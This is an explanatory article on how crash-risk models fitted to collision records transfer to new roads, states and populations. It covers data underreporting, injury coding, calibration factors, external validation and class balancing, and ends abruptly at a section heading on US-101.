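# How crash-risk models learned from collision records perform on new roads, people and vehicles, and how their safety is assured

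## How models learn crash risk, and why a new setting can break them

A crash-risk model is a statistical or machine-learning model fitted to records of past collisions. It predicts how often crashes will happen, when one is likely, or how badly people will be hurt. Road agencies use such models to choose which junctions to rebuild, carmakers use them to summon ambulances, and insurers use them to set drivers' premiums. Companies seeking approval for an automated driving system cite collision statistics as evidence that it is safe.

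Engineers fit a crash-risk model to one state's highways or one decade's cars, and people then apply it to other roads, vehicles or drivers because local data are scarce or because the new vehicle or type of driver has no crash history yet. The predictions sometimes stay accurate and sometimes fail badly, and the usual test scores are of little use in predicting which will happen.

### What the models predict

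Road agencies mostly want to know how many crashes a year to expect on a stretch of road or at a junction. The standard tool is an equation called a safety performance function, whose main inputs are traffic volume and road length. *A state-of-practice review on Crash Prediction Modelling* (Dragomanovits, Basta and colleagues, 2022) describes how agencies use the predictions to identify hazardous sites and judge countermeasures. A site's own crash history is a poor guide to either, because crashes at any one place are few and vary at random. A junction that has unusually many crashes one year tends to have fewer the next, even if nobody changes anything there.

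Real-time crash prediction works on a scale of minutes and aims to warn traffic managers while they can still act. Man, Quddus and Theofilatos built such a model for the M1 motorway in England in *Exploring Transferability of Real-time Crash Prediction Models using Transfer Learning* (2022). Detectors in the road measured flow, speed, the gaps between vehicles and the share of time a vehicle was overhead, in each lane every minute. For each crash, the researchers took data from the nearest upstream detector and one neighbour on either side of it. They summarised the preceding half hour in five-minute slices, which gave 234 variables, and trained a neural network to distinguish the half hours before crashes from ordinary traffic.

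The third task is to predict how badly people are hurt, given that a crash has happened. *Predicting person-level injury severity using crash narratives* (2025) describes the traditional form as classification into levels such as fatal, severe, minor and damage only. Typical inputs are seat-belt use, age and delta-V, the change in a vehicle's velocity during the crash. The outcome may be a police officer's code or a medical measure such as the Injury Severity Score, and the choice between them matters a good deal, as explained below.

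*Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling* (2026) traces the methods used to fit crash-risk models from logistic regression and decision trees on police reports to random forests and deep networks, with accuracy rising over time. It also cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that a gap persists between a model's offline accuracy and its usefulness in live operation. A better fitting method will not close this gap where the problem is in the data.

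### The records, and the miles behind them

Most crash data begin with a police report. In the United States, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), samples these reports in a database called CRSS. It covers all road users and all severities, from minor vehicle damage to death, but contains only what the officer wrote down. A second database, CISS, holds in-depth investigations of far fewer crashes, with injuries scored from medical records. According to *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), CISS includes a crash only if at least one passenger vehicle was towed. It also excludes injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so a severity model fitted to CISS has no examples of them.

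Sensors in roads and vehicles can supply records of ordinary driving as well as the moments before a crash. Insurance claims are the other main source of data. In British Columbia every vehicle owner must buy basic cover from one provincial insurer, so its claims file spans the whole province. *Underreporting and selection bias of serious road traffic injuries* (Branion-Calles, Godfreyson and colleagues, 2025) linked that file to police and hospital records for 2015 to 2019. The claims file held 46,136 serious injuries to drivers, against 5,976 in police data. But the insurer defined "serious" more loosely, and only 7.6% of those claims matched a hospital admission.

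Calculating a crash rate from any of these files also requires exposure, the amount of driving during which a crash could have happened, usually counted in vehicle miles. Dragomanovits and colleagues call it "probably the single most important variable" in crash prediction. *Exploring the Transferability of Safety Performance Functions* (Farid, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2016) reports 10,028 crashes on rural divided highways in Florida over three years and 5,120 in California over two. Florida had more crashes per year but fewer per 100 million vehicle miles (47.7, against 53.9 in California), because its drivers covered more miles on those roads. The published rates imply about 21 billion vehicle miles in Florida over the three years and 9.5 billion in California over the two.

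The same difficulty affects any question about risk factors. Suppose 20% of a county's crashes happen on wet roads. If 10% of the driving is on wet roads, a wet mile is 2.25 times as risky as a dry one. If 30% is, a wet mile is only about 0.6 times as risky. The crash records are identical in both cases, so modelling them cannot show which is true without a measure of the driving that ended without a crash. Man and colleagues had that measure because the M1 detectors ran continuously, and their data for 2017 held 257 crash cases and 16,359,163 non-crash cases.

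Severity models avoid this problem because they start from the fact that a crash has happened. But they still have a denominator, which is all crashes, including trivial ones.

### Four ways a new setting can differ

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data it is used on. It takes several forms, which need different remedies.

The inputs in a new setting may differ from those the model was fitted to. In the data of Farid and colleagues, the average Florida section carried 25,710 vehicles a day and the average Ohio section 9,897. The Florida average is nearly three Ohio standard deviations above the Ohio average. Few Ohio roads carry that much traffic, so an equation fitted in Ohio has to extrapolate. This does no harm if the fitted curve still holds at high volumes, but the Ohio data cannot be used to determine whether it does.

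The base rate, or overall frequency of the outcome, can also differ. On the same class of road, Ohio had 32.8 crashes per 100 million vehicle miles and California had 53.9. The mix of crash types also varied between states. Single-vehicle crashes outnumbered multi-vehicle crashes in Ohio, while Florida had about four multi-vehicle crashes for every single-vehicle crash. A model can therefore predict the total in a new state roughly correctly but get the numbers of single-vehicle and multi-vehicle crashes wrong.

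A harder case arises when the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so that the same traffic on the same width of road carries a different risk. In their review, Dragomanovits and colleagues give an example from two-lane rural roads, where the curve linking traffic volume to crashes has one shape on bends and another on straight sections. American practice had been to fit the curve on straight roads and multiply by a correction for bends. Multiplying raises or lowers a curve without changing its shape, so Gooch and colleagues, who found the difference, argued for separate equations for bends and straight sections.

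The last kind of shift is a difference in what gets recorded and how it is labelled, which can occur even when nothing on the road has changed.

### Missing crashes and disputed injuries

Many crashes are missing from police records. For 2019, Blincoe and colleagues estimated that 59.7% of damage-only crashes and 31.9% of injury crashes in the United States went unreported. These rates rely on a household survey from 2009 and 2010, so the decimals are unreliable, but it is plausible that underreporting falls steeply as severity rises. About a third of minor injuries are missing from police data, compared with 6% of serious injuries and no deaths.

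The year's 33,621 fatal crashes made up about 1 in 200 police-reported crashes, but only about 1 in 420 when unreported crashes are included. A severity model fitted to police records and then installed in cars that detect every collision, however minor, would initially estimate the risk of death at about twice its true level.

Reporting rules also vary by place. A crash requires a police report when damage reaches $300 in Arizona and $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont, while Pennsylvania requires one when a vehicle has to be towed. A crash-count equation fitted in Arizona and used in Vermont could therefore predict too many reported crashes, even if the two states' roads and drivers were identical.

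Some people's crashes are also more likely to be missing than others'. Branion-Calles and colleagues studied 4,850 drivers admitted to hospital in British Columbia and found 61.4% in police data, 72.0% in insurance claims, and 24.0% in neither. Drivers aged 65 and over had almost 13 times the odds of being absent from both, compared with those aged 45 to 54. People who had received income assistance had about two and a half times the odds of those who had not. Some of these drivers may seem absent only because their records were not matched between files. Even so, a model fitted to police or claims data would have too few badly hurt older drivers to learn from, and severity predictions matter most for them.

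The input data are also flawed. The National Academies' *Strategies to Improve Reporting of Impaired and Distracted Driving* (2026) distinguishes reporting errors, where a crash never enters the file, from recording errors, where it enters with wrong or missing information. Its literature review cites a study in which police had coded alcohol for only 44% of the drivers whose hospital records noted it. Distraction is even harder to detect, since drivers rarely admit to it and the evidence is usually gone.

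American police grade injuries on the KABCO scale: killed (K), incapacitating injury (A), non-incapacitating injury (B), possible injury (C) and no injury (O). Officers assign the letter at the scene, without medical training and often without examining anyone. States have not all used the same definitions. A separate National Academies report describes a 2012 attempt to standardise them, which renamed A "suspected serious injury". Doctors use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which scores each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal), and summarise a patient by the highest score.

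Blincoe and colleagues compared the two scales for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Of the people police had coded A, 32% had only a minor injury and another 31% a moderate one. Of those coded uninjured, 26% were hurt. The data date from 1982 to 1986 because newer investigations do not cover these road users. More recent evidence from British Columbia shows a similar mismatch. Police there define a major injury as one needing an overnight hospital stay, but only about half of the drivers they recorded as killed or with a major injury had a matching admission. In Michigan, the same concern led Bowman, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) to link police reports with ambulance records in *GDPR-anonymous population overlap estimation*.

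Recording can also change over time within one country. Many British police forces used to let officers judge whether an injury was "serious", but now have them pick injuries from a list, which software converts into a grade. The Department for Transport's *Guide to severity adjustments for reported road casualties Great Britain* estimates that the two main new systems initially raised the number of serious injuries recorded nationally by 5% to 15%. The number rose markedly for London's Metropolitan Police but changed little in Durham, apparently because staff there had already been checking severities case by case. A model fitted to the old figures and tested on the new ones would under-predict serious injury, by an amount that depended on the police force, and its users might look for a cause in the cars or the roads. NHTSA's injury counts stepped up in 2016 for a similar reason, when CRSS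 replaced an older sample.

### How to tell whether a model works

Medical statisticians have long studied these tests, and their terms also apply to crash-risk models. Discrimination is how well a model ranks riskier cases above safer ones. It is usually measured by the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes the AUC as the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

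Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 1,000 crashes a 5% chance of serious injury, about 50 should turn out serious. A model can rank cases well by risk and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model for ovarian tumours. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but surgeons following the output would withhold advanced surgery from women who almost certainly have cancer.

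Recalibration means adjusting a model's predictions with local data while keeping most of its structure. The simplest version for crash counts uses a single factor. If the equation predicts 200 crashes across a state's roads and 150 happened, an analyst multiplies every prediction by 0.75. This corrects the total after a shift in the base rate, but it leaves the ranking of roads unchanged, so it can't fix an equation whose curve has the wrong shape.

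Once a model has a threshold for raising alarms, it can also be judged by its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Accuracy is a poor substitute when crashes are rare, because a program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.998% of the time on the M1 data.

All of these numbers depend on the test data. Testers commonly shuffle one dataset and hold some of it back. Man and colleagues, for instance, fitted their first model on 70% of their M1 cases and tested it on the other 30%. Such a test can show whether a model has merely memorised its examples. It reveals little about how the model would perform in a new setting, because shuffling leaves both parts with the same road and year, the same mix of traffic, and the same police forces filling in the same forms. Readings taken minutes apart at the same detector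 can even be divided between the two parts.

External validation tests a fitted model on data from a place, time, fleet or population not used to fit it. When Man and colleagues ran their M1 model unchanged on two other motorways, and on the M1 a year later, the AUC was around 0.5. Medical models have shown smaller drops. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 review, found that the AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on outside data, and that more than two thirds of the studies had done no external validation. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) also call external validation "often neglected" in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*.

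As a compromise, researchers with only one dataset can split it by source if they know where its parts came from. *Tutorial*, a 2024 guide to prediction research on blood clots, advises against random splits and recommends leaving out one hospital at a time, fitting the model on the rest and testing it on the one left out. The road equivalent is to leave out a state, a motorway or a police force. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) also favours this approach, and adds that a random split wastes data because the model has less to learn from and the part held back is often too small to judge it by. The small test set is a serious problem with crash data, since holding back 30 per cent of 257 crashes leaves only 77 for testing.

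### The same model on a quieter road

A change in the base rate of crashes alone can make a working alarm unreliable. Suppose a real-time model with 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity judges 100,000 short stretches of traffic on each of two roads. On the first road, 1 stretch in 100 ends in a crash, compared with 1 in 500 on the second.

| Per 100,000 cases | 1 in 100 is a crash | 1 in 500 is a crash |
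|---|---|---|
| Crash cases | 1,000 | 200 |
| Crashes flagged (70%) | 700 | 140 |
| False alarms (10% of non-crash cases) | 9,900 | 9,980 |
| All alarms | 10,600 | 10,120 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 6.6% | 1.4% |

The control room on the second road receives almost as many alarms as the one on the first, so operators can't tell from the number of alarms that anything is wrong. But the second road has 71 false alarms for every true one, compared with 14 on the first. If a response has drawbacks, as lowering the speed limit or sending a patrol does, then acting on the alarms is worthwhile only where the benefit of responding to one true alarm outweighs the drawbacks of responding to 71 false ones. An operator could easily decide to act on the alarms on the first road but not on the second.

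The AUC stays the same however rare crashes become on the new road, provided crash and non-crash cases each score as they did on the old one. It combines sensitivity and specificity over every threshold, and neither depends on the proportion of crashes, because sensitivity is calculated from crash cases alone and specificity from non-crash cases alone. Van Calster and colleagues give a separate reason for caution, which applies to common and rare events alike. They point out that the AUC ignores the consequences of missed cases and false alarms, so no AUC value is high enough to label a model useful.

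The change does affect calibration. Flagged cases that used to carry an average crash risk of 6.6% now carry 1.4%, so the old probabilities are nearly five times too high. Recalibration can correct them by multiplying the odds of every prediction by about 0.2, the ratio of the new road's base odds to the old road's. It doesn't improve the alarms, however. The operator can raise the threshold to cut false alarms, but will then miss more crashes. Separating crash from non-crash traffic more accurately would take a better model.

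Crashes are rarer on real motorways than in either column. The M1 data held about one crash case in 64,000, and at that rate the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 9,100 false alarms for every true one. Researchers seldom work with data in that proportion. Man and colleagues, short of computing power, kept a random 500,000 of the non-crash cases, which leaves one crash in about 1,950. Thinning the data this way does not bias sensitivity, specificity or the AUC, but it makes the share of alarms that are true about thirty times higher than it would be on the road.

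## Crash-count equations moved from one American state to another

Road agencies routinely borrow safety performance functions from other places, and an official handbook explains how to do it. For a section of divided rural highway, the usual form of the equation is

N = a × L × V^b

where N is the number of crashes a year, L is the length in miles and V is the average number of vehicles a day. Analysts estimate a and b from past crashes. The exponent b describes how crashes grow with traffic. If b is 1, twice the traffic brings twice the crashes, and if it is below 1, crashes grow more slowly than traffic. When Farid and colleagues fitted such an equation to Florida and Ohio together, b came to 1.04 in both states, but a was 46% lower in Ohio. A mile carrying 10,000 vehicles a day would have about 2.2 crashes a year in Florida and 1.2 in Ohio.

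Crash counts are never negative and most are small, so ordinary linear regression suits them badly. Poisson regression handles counts but assumes that their variance equals their mean. In the Florida data, the average section had 7.6 crashes over three years, and the variance was 225. Differences in traffic and length account for part of that spread, and the rest comes from bends, driveways, local drivers and other factors the equation omits. Analysts therefore use negative binomial regression, in which a section with an expected count of m has a variance of m + km², where k is the over-dispersion parameter. A high k means that sections with the same traffic and length still differ a lot, so a prediction for any single section is unreliable.

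The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials published its handbook, the Highway Safety Manual, in 2010. The National Academies' *Calibration and Development of State-DOT-Specific Safety Performance Functions* (2024) describes two kinds of equation in the manual. Screening equations use little more than traffic and road length, and help agencies find sites with unusually many crashes. Design equations predict the number of crashes on a standard road, then multiply it by an adjustment factor for each way the actual road differs. The standard divided rural highway has 12-foot lanes, 8-foot paved shoulders, a 30-foot median, no street lighting and no speed cameras.

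An agency without its own equations can use the manual's. According to Dragomanovits and colleagues, the data for these came from only five states: California, Michigan, Minnesota, Texas and Washington. The equation for divided rural highways uses data from only California and Texas.

### One multiplier for a whole state

The manual adjusts for local differences by multiplying its predictions by a single calibration factor, which is the number of observed crashes divided by the number predicted at a sample of local sites.

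Suppose the national equation predicts 160 crashes a year at an agency's sites, half of them on quiet roads and half on busy ones, and the records show 200. The calibration factor is 200 / 160 = 1.25.

| | Predicted | Observed | Predicted × 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet roads | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| Busy roads | 80 | 140 | 100 |
| All sites | 160 | 200 | 200 |

The total is now right, but the prediction for quiet roads, which was 20 too high, is now 40 too high, and the prediction for busy roads is still 40 too low. Crashes in this invented state rise more steeply with traffic than in the national equation, so the exponent is wrong, and the factor changes only a. One multiplier also can't correct for differences in the effects of design, such as narrow shoulders mattering more locally than they did in the original data.

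Srinivasan and colleagues proposed a calibration function that raises each prediction to a power before multiplying it, so that local data can change the curve's shape as well as its height. The National Academies review reports that it outperformed a single factor in a later comparison. However, of the 19 state transport departments that described their method in the National Academies survey, 16 used only the manual's factor, one used calibration functions and two used both.

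Farid and colleagues collected calibration factors published by other researchers. On divided rural highways the factor was 0.98 in Missouri, 0.97 in North Carolina and 0.78 in Oregon. In the Messina-Catania area of Italy it ranged from 1.14 to 1.43 depending on the year, and on urban roads in Riyadh it was 0.31. An equation with a factor near 1, like Missouri's, can still be wrong for both quiet and busy roads, because the errors can cancel out. Riyadh's roads may have had about a third of the injury crashes that the American equation predicted, or its police may have recorded only about a third of those that happened. The factor adjusts predictions to match recorded crashes, so an agency can't tell from its value how much of the adjustment is due to the roads.

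### Florida, Ohio and California

Farid and colleagues ran a fuller test by fitting equations in three states and applying each state's equations to the others. Their data covered 1,320 sections of divided rural highway in Florida, 1,261 in Ohio and 1,349 in California, totaling between 665 and 836 miles in each state. The crashes occurred from 2009 to 2011 in Florida and Ohio, and from 2009 to 2010 in California. The researchers fitted separate equations for all crashes, for three levels of injury severity, and for single-vehicle and multi-vehicle crashes.

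The researchers measured success with the transfer index, which compares three equations on the target state's data: the borrowed equation, the target state's own ("home") equation, and one containing only a constant fitted to the target state's crashes. Each gets a log-likelihood, a score for how probable the observed counts would be if the equation were true. The index is the borrowed equation's gain in log-likelihood over the constant, divided by the home equation's gain over the constant. It is 1 if the borrowed equation does as well as the home one, 0 if it does no better than the constant, and negative if it does worse than the constant. The researchers applied no calibration factor before computing the index.

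| Equation from | Used in | All crashes | Fatal and incapacitating | Single-vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | California | 0.72 | 0.58 | −0.86 |
| California | Florida | 0.45 | 0.35 | −20.82 |
| Ohio | California | 0.43 | −1.00 | 0.51 |
| California | Ohio | 0.17 | −3.42 | 0.19 |
| Florida | Ohio | −0.27 | −9.67 | 0.63 |
| Ohio | Florida | −0.37 | −7.46 | −6.37 |

For all crashes, Florida and California could use each other's equations with some loss of accuracy, but Florida and Ohio would have done better with a constant than with each other's equations. Farid and colleagues suggest that snow and lighter tourism set Ohio apart. They also mention reporting thresholds, which explain the difference poorly. For most of the period, Ohio required a report at $400 of damage, less than Florida ($500) or California ($750), which should have raised Ohio's count. Thresholds also mainly affect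 damage-only crashes, but the gap was wider for injury crashes, at 10.3 per 100 million vehicle miles in Ohio against 22.9 in Florida and 21.0 in California.

The single-vehicle column follows a different pattern. Florida's equation did well in Ohio and badly in California, and California's did even worse in Florida. The exponents for traffic volume differ here. According to the three-state fit, doubling the traffic raises single-vehicle crashes by 24% in Florida, 67% in Ohio and 85% in California. On a mile with 5,000 vehicles a day, the Florida and California equations predict almost the same number of crashes, 0.52 and 0.50 a year. At 40,000 vehicles a day, Florida's predicts 1.0 and California's 3.2. A calibration factor that corrected California's equation on Florida's busiest roads would make it predict less than a third of the crashes on the quiet ones.

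The score of −20.82 is probably so extreme partly because of how the index is calculated. The index divides by the gain that Florida's own equation makes over a constant, and a small gain inflates the score. That gain may be small because traffic has so little effect on single-vehicle crashes in Florida. The equation still transferred badly, but not forty times as badly as one with a score of −0.5.

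### What calibration repaired

For all crashes, Farid and colleagues also measured the average error per section before and after applying the manual's calibration factor. In Ohio, calibration reduced the error of Florida's equation from 2.33 to 1.42 crashes per section and that of California's equation from 2.09 to 1.42. The two borrowed equations also had nearly equal errors after calibration in the other states. The errors were about 5.1 in Florida, using the equations from Ohio and California, and about 2.7 in California, using those from Florida and Ohio.

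So the equations for all crashes had nearly the same shape in all three states, and their transfer indices were low mostly because they predicted the wrong overall number of crashes. The joint fits agree, since only single-vehicle crashes needed a different exponent once each state had its own constant and amount of scatter. The researchers did not repeat the calibration test on single-vehicle crashes, where adjusting by one multiplier was most likely to fail.

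Calibration did not always reduce the average error, even for all crashes. Ohio's equation missed by an average of 4.61 crashes per section in Florida before calibration and 5.15 after. Most sections have few crashes and a few have very many, so an equation that predicts too low everywhere can be close on most sections. Raising every prediction to match the state total then makes the prediction for a typical section worse. An agency that needs a correct total should still calibrate, but other measures of error may not improve.

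Farid and colleagues proposed a finer correction, adapted from the empirical Bayes method that road engineers use to reduce the effect of chance. It replaces each prediction with a weighted average of that prediction and the section's own crash count. The weight on the prediction is 1 / (1 + kN), where N is the predicted count, so it shrinks as k grows. For example, if k is 0.5 and the equation predicts 4 crashes on a section that had 10, the weight is one third and the corrected figure is 8. With this correction, the average error of Florida's equation in Ohio fell to 0.68 and the mean squared error to 0.66.

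The researchers almost certainly tested the correction on the same crashes they had used to calculate it, because a mean squared error of 0.66 is too low for fresh data. Ohio's sections averaged 2.0 crashes each, and counts of that size vary by chance with a variance of at least about 2.0. Even someone who knew every section's true long-run rate would have a mean squared error of about 2 on fresh data. The method may well help on later years, but this test does not measure by how much. The method also needs a crash history for every section, and as Farid and colleagues acknowledge, an agency with that could fit its own equation.

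### Whether pooling states helped

Farid and colleagues conclude that equations fitted to data from several states transfer better, and they recommend using data from at least two. The pooled equations score close to 1, but only in states that had contributed data, and they contain separate terms for each of those states. The high scores therefore show that a state's own crash data help to predict its crashes.

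The scores for the state left out are less encouraging. For all crashes, the equation fitted to Florida and Ohio together scored 0.720 in California, where the one fitted to Florida alone had scored 0.716. The equation for Ohio and California together scored 0.454 in Florida, against 0.453 for California alone. The paper does not say which state's terms the researchers used for a state outside the pool, but they probably used one donor's, because the scores are nearly identical. If so, neither comparison tests pooling. The fit for Florida and California needed no separate constant or exponent for all crashes, so it was a genuine blend. In Ohio it scored −0.03, better than Florida alone but worse than California alone.

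The researchers also tested the three-state equation for all crashes in a fourth state, Washington, where it scored 0.344. This shows that the equation performed better than a constant there. The researchers also take the score as evidence for pooling, but they give no score for any single state's equation in Washington, so it is unclear whether pooling helped.

To compare similar roads, Farid and colleagues repeated the exchange using only sections with lanes at least 12 feet wide, wide shoulders and wide medians. The score for Ohio's equation in California rose from 0.43 to 0.84, and the score for California's equation in Ohio rose from 0.17 to 0.51, which suggests that some of the original gap came from road design. But the score for Florida's equation in California fell from 0.72 to −0.08. Few Florida sections met these criteria, since the state's shoulders averaged only 4.2 feet, and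 the small sample may explain the drop.

### Two neighbouring Czech regions

*A feasibility study for developing a transferable accident prediction model* (Ambros and Sedoník, 2016) tested transfer between South Moravia and Zlín, adjoining regions in the southeast of the Czech Republic. Transfer might be easier there than between states as far apart as Florida, Ohio and California. The study used rural, undivided sections of the same class of national road, excluding junctions, and divided them into segments averaging about 200 metres. South Moravia had 1,156 segments and 1,249 injury accidents over eight years, while Zlín had 1,168 segments and 817 accidents. The Czech Traffic Police supplied the accident data for both regions, which removes a difference in data source that can complicate comparisons between American states.

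Their equations used traffic, length and how sharply the road bends. Adding variables such as speed limits and hard shoulders explained only 2 to 3 percentage points more of the systematic variation. The researchers then applied each region's equation to the other region, after calibrating it with the ratio of observed to predicted accidents that the American manual prescribes.

The borrowed equations had higher squared errors than the local ones in both directions. Ambros and Sedoník also drew cumulative residual plots, which order the road pieces from least to most traffic and keep a running total of observed minus predicted accidents. If the equation's curve has the right shape, the total fluctuates around zero. When the South Moravian equation was used in Zlín, the total drifted outside the limits expected from chance. The invented example of quiet and busy roads illustrates the same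 failure, which occurred here between neighbouring regions after calibration.

An equation fitted to both regions together did about as well as the local one in Zlín and better than the local one in South Moravia. Ambros and Sedoník expect a combined national equation to outperform regional ones as more regions are added. That is plausible for regions that contribute data. As in the American study, though, the researchers tested the pooled equation on the same accidents they had used to fit it, and they held back no third region for testing.

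They found that the equations lost almost no accuracy when moved between periods, with squared errors differing by less than 1%. But the periods were five-year windows within an eight-year span, so any two shared at least two years of accidents, which makes this a mild test of how well the equations work in later years.

### Machine learning on the same task

A flexible model could learn the shape of the curve from the data instead of assuming it. Hesham Rakha and Mohamed Farag tested this at Virginia Tech in *Investigating the Applicability of Machine Learning to the Development of Safety Performance Functions* (April 2026). They combined crash records with traffic volumes, speed limits and road geometry, including curvature and whether a section was a bridge, a merge or a reversible lane. They compared conventional machine-learning models and neural networks with a zero-inflated negative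 binomial model, which allows for more sections without crashes than the standard regression predicts.

ExtraTrees, which averages the predictions of many decision trees grown with random splits, performed best. Machine learning halved the average absolute error of the statistical models and raised R², the share of variation in crash counts that the predictions account for, from 0.22 to 0.90. Training on a section's average over several years worked better than training on each year separately, because so many sections have no crashes in a single year. Errors were larger on sections with many crashes, which are the ones agencies most want to find.

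An R² of 0.90 is very high for crash counts. Chance variation would limit even a perfect model to about 0.88 on new data from the Ohio sections that Farid and colleagues studied, and to about 0.97 on the Florida sections. An R² of 0.90 is possible for the Virginia Tech data, because they may vary more and averaging over years removes some of the chance variation. The result still needs a more demanding test than a random split, which can overstate a flexible model's accuracy.

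The published results include no test outside the area that supplied the training data, so they do not show whether the gain would hold in another state. It may not, because a tree model's predictions stay flat at traffic volumes beyond the range of its training data. The old equation extends its curve to those volumes, though the extension may be wrong. Rakha and Farag also conclude that traffic and length are insufficient as inputs and that other road characteristics matter equally. If they are right, an agency borrowing such a model would need records of all those characteristics, coded in the same way. Ambros and Sedoník found that extra variables helped little, but they had already included bends and were fitting a much simpler kind of model.

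### Local equations and small agencies

Local equations can fit the curve relating crashes to traffic as well as the crash total. In Alabama, Mehta and Lou compared the calibrated national equation with local ones on 2,000 road segments set aside for testing, and a local equation with added terms for lane width, speed limit and year performed best. Virginia built equations covering 98% of the road locations it maintains, according to the Federal Highway Administration's guide *Developing and Using State-Specific SPFs in Virginia*.

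However, a local equation does not always predict better than a calibrated one borrowed from elsewhere. In the Italian study that Farid and colleagues cite, the two gave predictions that were not very different. Farid and colleagues' own data show a similar result for all crashes. They published errors for equations fitted to two states at once, and solving for each state's share gives an average error of roughly 1.5 crashes per section for an equation with Ohio's own terms, compared with 1.42 for the calibrated equations borrowed from Florida and California.

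Small agencies also object that they have too few crashes to fit their own equations. Estimating one multiplier from 100 crashes leaves a standard error of at least 10%. Estimating an exponent takes more crashes, because they have to be spread over roads with very different traffic. Even with hundreds of accidents per region, Ambros and Sedoník could not fit several of their three-year equations. The National Academies report notes that Florida does not use equations that fit poorly, which usually come from small samples. Districts there rely on state-level equations when they assess safety for municipalities. The Canadian researchers Young and Park nevertheless favoured local equations for small municipalities after working in Regina, so a single city can sometimes have enough data.

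Money is a smaller obstacle to building local equations than one might expect. In the National Academies survey, answered by 46 of 51 state transport departments, 10 of the 25 that gave costs for local equations put them below $20,000 per type of road. One department spent $388,000 calibrating the manual's equations for freeways and ramps. Local equations tend to be simple ones used for screening, while departments mostly calibrate design equations, which need detailed road data. Among departments that had not built local equations, 10 of 15 cited a shortage of staff and 7 of 15 a shortage of data.

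For total crashes, then, a small agency can reasonably use another state's curve and estimate only the multiplier. This is much harder to justify for single-vehicle crashes, where the curves differed, and for the most serious crashes, where an uncalibrated equation could be worse than a constant. The most serious crashes also have the least local data. Ohio recorded 145 fatal and incapacitating crashes on its 1,261 sections in three years, and a single county would have only a few.

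An agency can check any borrowed equation's predictions separately on quiet and busy roads, using records it already needs for calibration. But six of the 20 departments that answered the survey's question on validation never compared calibrated predictions with reported crashes, and only two mentioned cumulative residual plots. Half of the 22 that reported on updates had computed their calibration factors once and never revised them.

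## Crash predictors moved between freeways and between cities

A real-time predictor, unlike a safety performance function, needs detector readings from the minutes before each crash. A road with newly installed detectors has no such history, so its operator must either wait years for enough crashes or use a model developed elsewhere. Some agencies also consider commercial products. Florida's transport department, FDOT, compared several and chose WayCare for a pilot study, for which it gathered traffic and crash data from 2015 to 2019 at two sites.

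### Matching crashes with ordinary traffic

Building a crash predictor starts with a list of crashes and the detectors nearest to each. For *A meta-learning approach to improving transferability for freeway traffic crash risk prediction*, Liao and Chen (2025) collected 79,192 crashes and over 1.5 billion crash-free instances from 14 Californian freeways, covering the first halves of 2017 and 2022. For each crash, they took the preceding 15 minutes of speed, flow and occupancy (the share of time a vehicle is over the detector) from two stations upstream and two downstream. They calculated the average and standard deviation of each measure at each station in five-minute slices, which gave 72 variables. They dropped a third of the crashes because detector data were faulty or missing, leaving 52,710.

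The choice of crash-free cases matters just as much. If many of the crashes happen in the evening rush and the crash-free cases come from all hours, a classifier can score well by recognising the evening rush. Matched sampling prevents this by pairing each crash with readings from the same place at a comparable time when no crash occurred. Liao and Chen matched one crash-free case to each crash in this way, so they used only about 1 in 28,000 of their crash-free instances.

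Matching also hides real differences in risk between sites. A junction that is dangerous at every hour looks normal when it is compared only with itself. An operator can use a matched model to see when a site is riskier than usual for that site and hour, but not to see which of two sites is riskier. Man and colleagues also object that matched samples are sensitive to which crash-free cases the researchers happen to draw, and they preferred to start from the full record.

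If the police log a crash late, traffic readings from the minutes just before the logged time already show the queue it caused, and the model learns to detect crashes instead of predicting them. A warning only a minute before a crash is also of little use to a control room. Man and colleagues excluded data from the five minutes closest to each crash, while Liao and Chen kept it.

Training then adjusts the weights of a classifier, usually a neural network, until crash cases score close to 1 and crash-free cases score close to 0.

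### What balancing does to the probabilities

A network trained on data with as few crashes as the M1's could reach almost perfect accuracy by never predicting a crash, so researchers balance the classes. They discard crash-free cases, copy crash cases or generate artificial ones, or give missed crashes more weight during training. After balancing, the network learns as if half of all cases were crashes, so its scores are crash probabilities at that rate rather than at the road's actual rate.

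Multiplying the odds, as after a change in base rate, converts a score back to a real risk:

real odds = score odds × (crashes per crash-free case on the road) / (crashes per crash-free case in the sample)

With a one-to-one sample and crashes as rare as on the M1 in 2017, the conversion gives these figures.

| Score | Odds in the balanced sample | Real risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 1 in 64,000 |
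| 0.90 | 9 to 1 | 1 in 7,100 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 1 in 640 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 1 in 65 |

A score of 0.9 corresponds to a risk of 1 in 7,100, so reading the score as a probability would greatly overstate the risk. The AUC does not measure this mismatch.

The formula assumes that the scores are calibrated within the sample and that the crash-free cases were chosen at random. If they were matched to crashes instead, the model needs a separate correction for each site and hour, based on how often crashes happen there at that hour. The scores are less likely to be calibrated if the network was trained partly on synthetic crashes. Applying the correction to a model from another road also requires the new road's crash rate, which police records can supply even if the road has never had a detector.

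### From northbound US-101 to its neighbours

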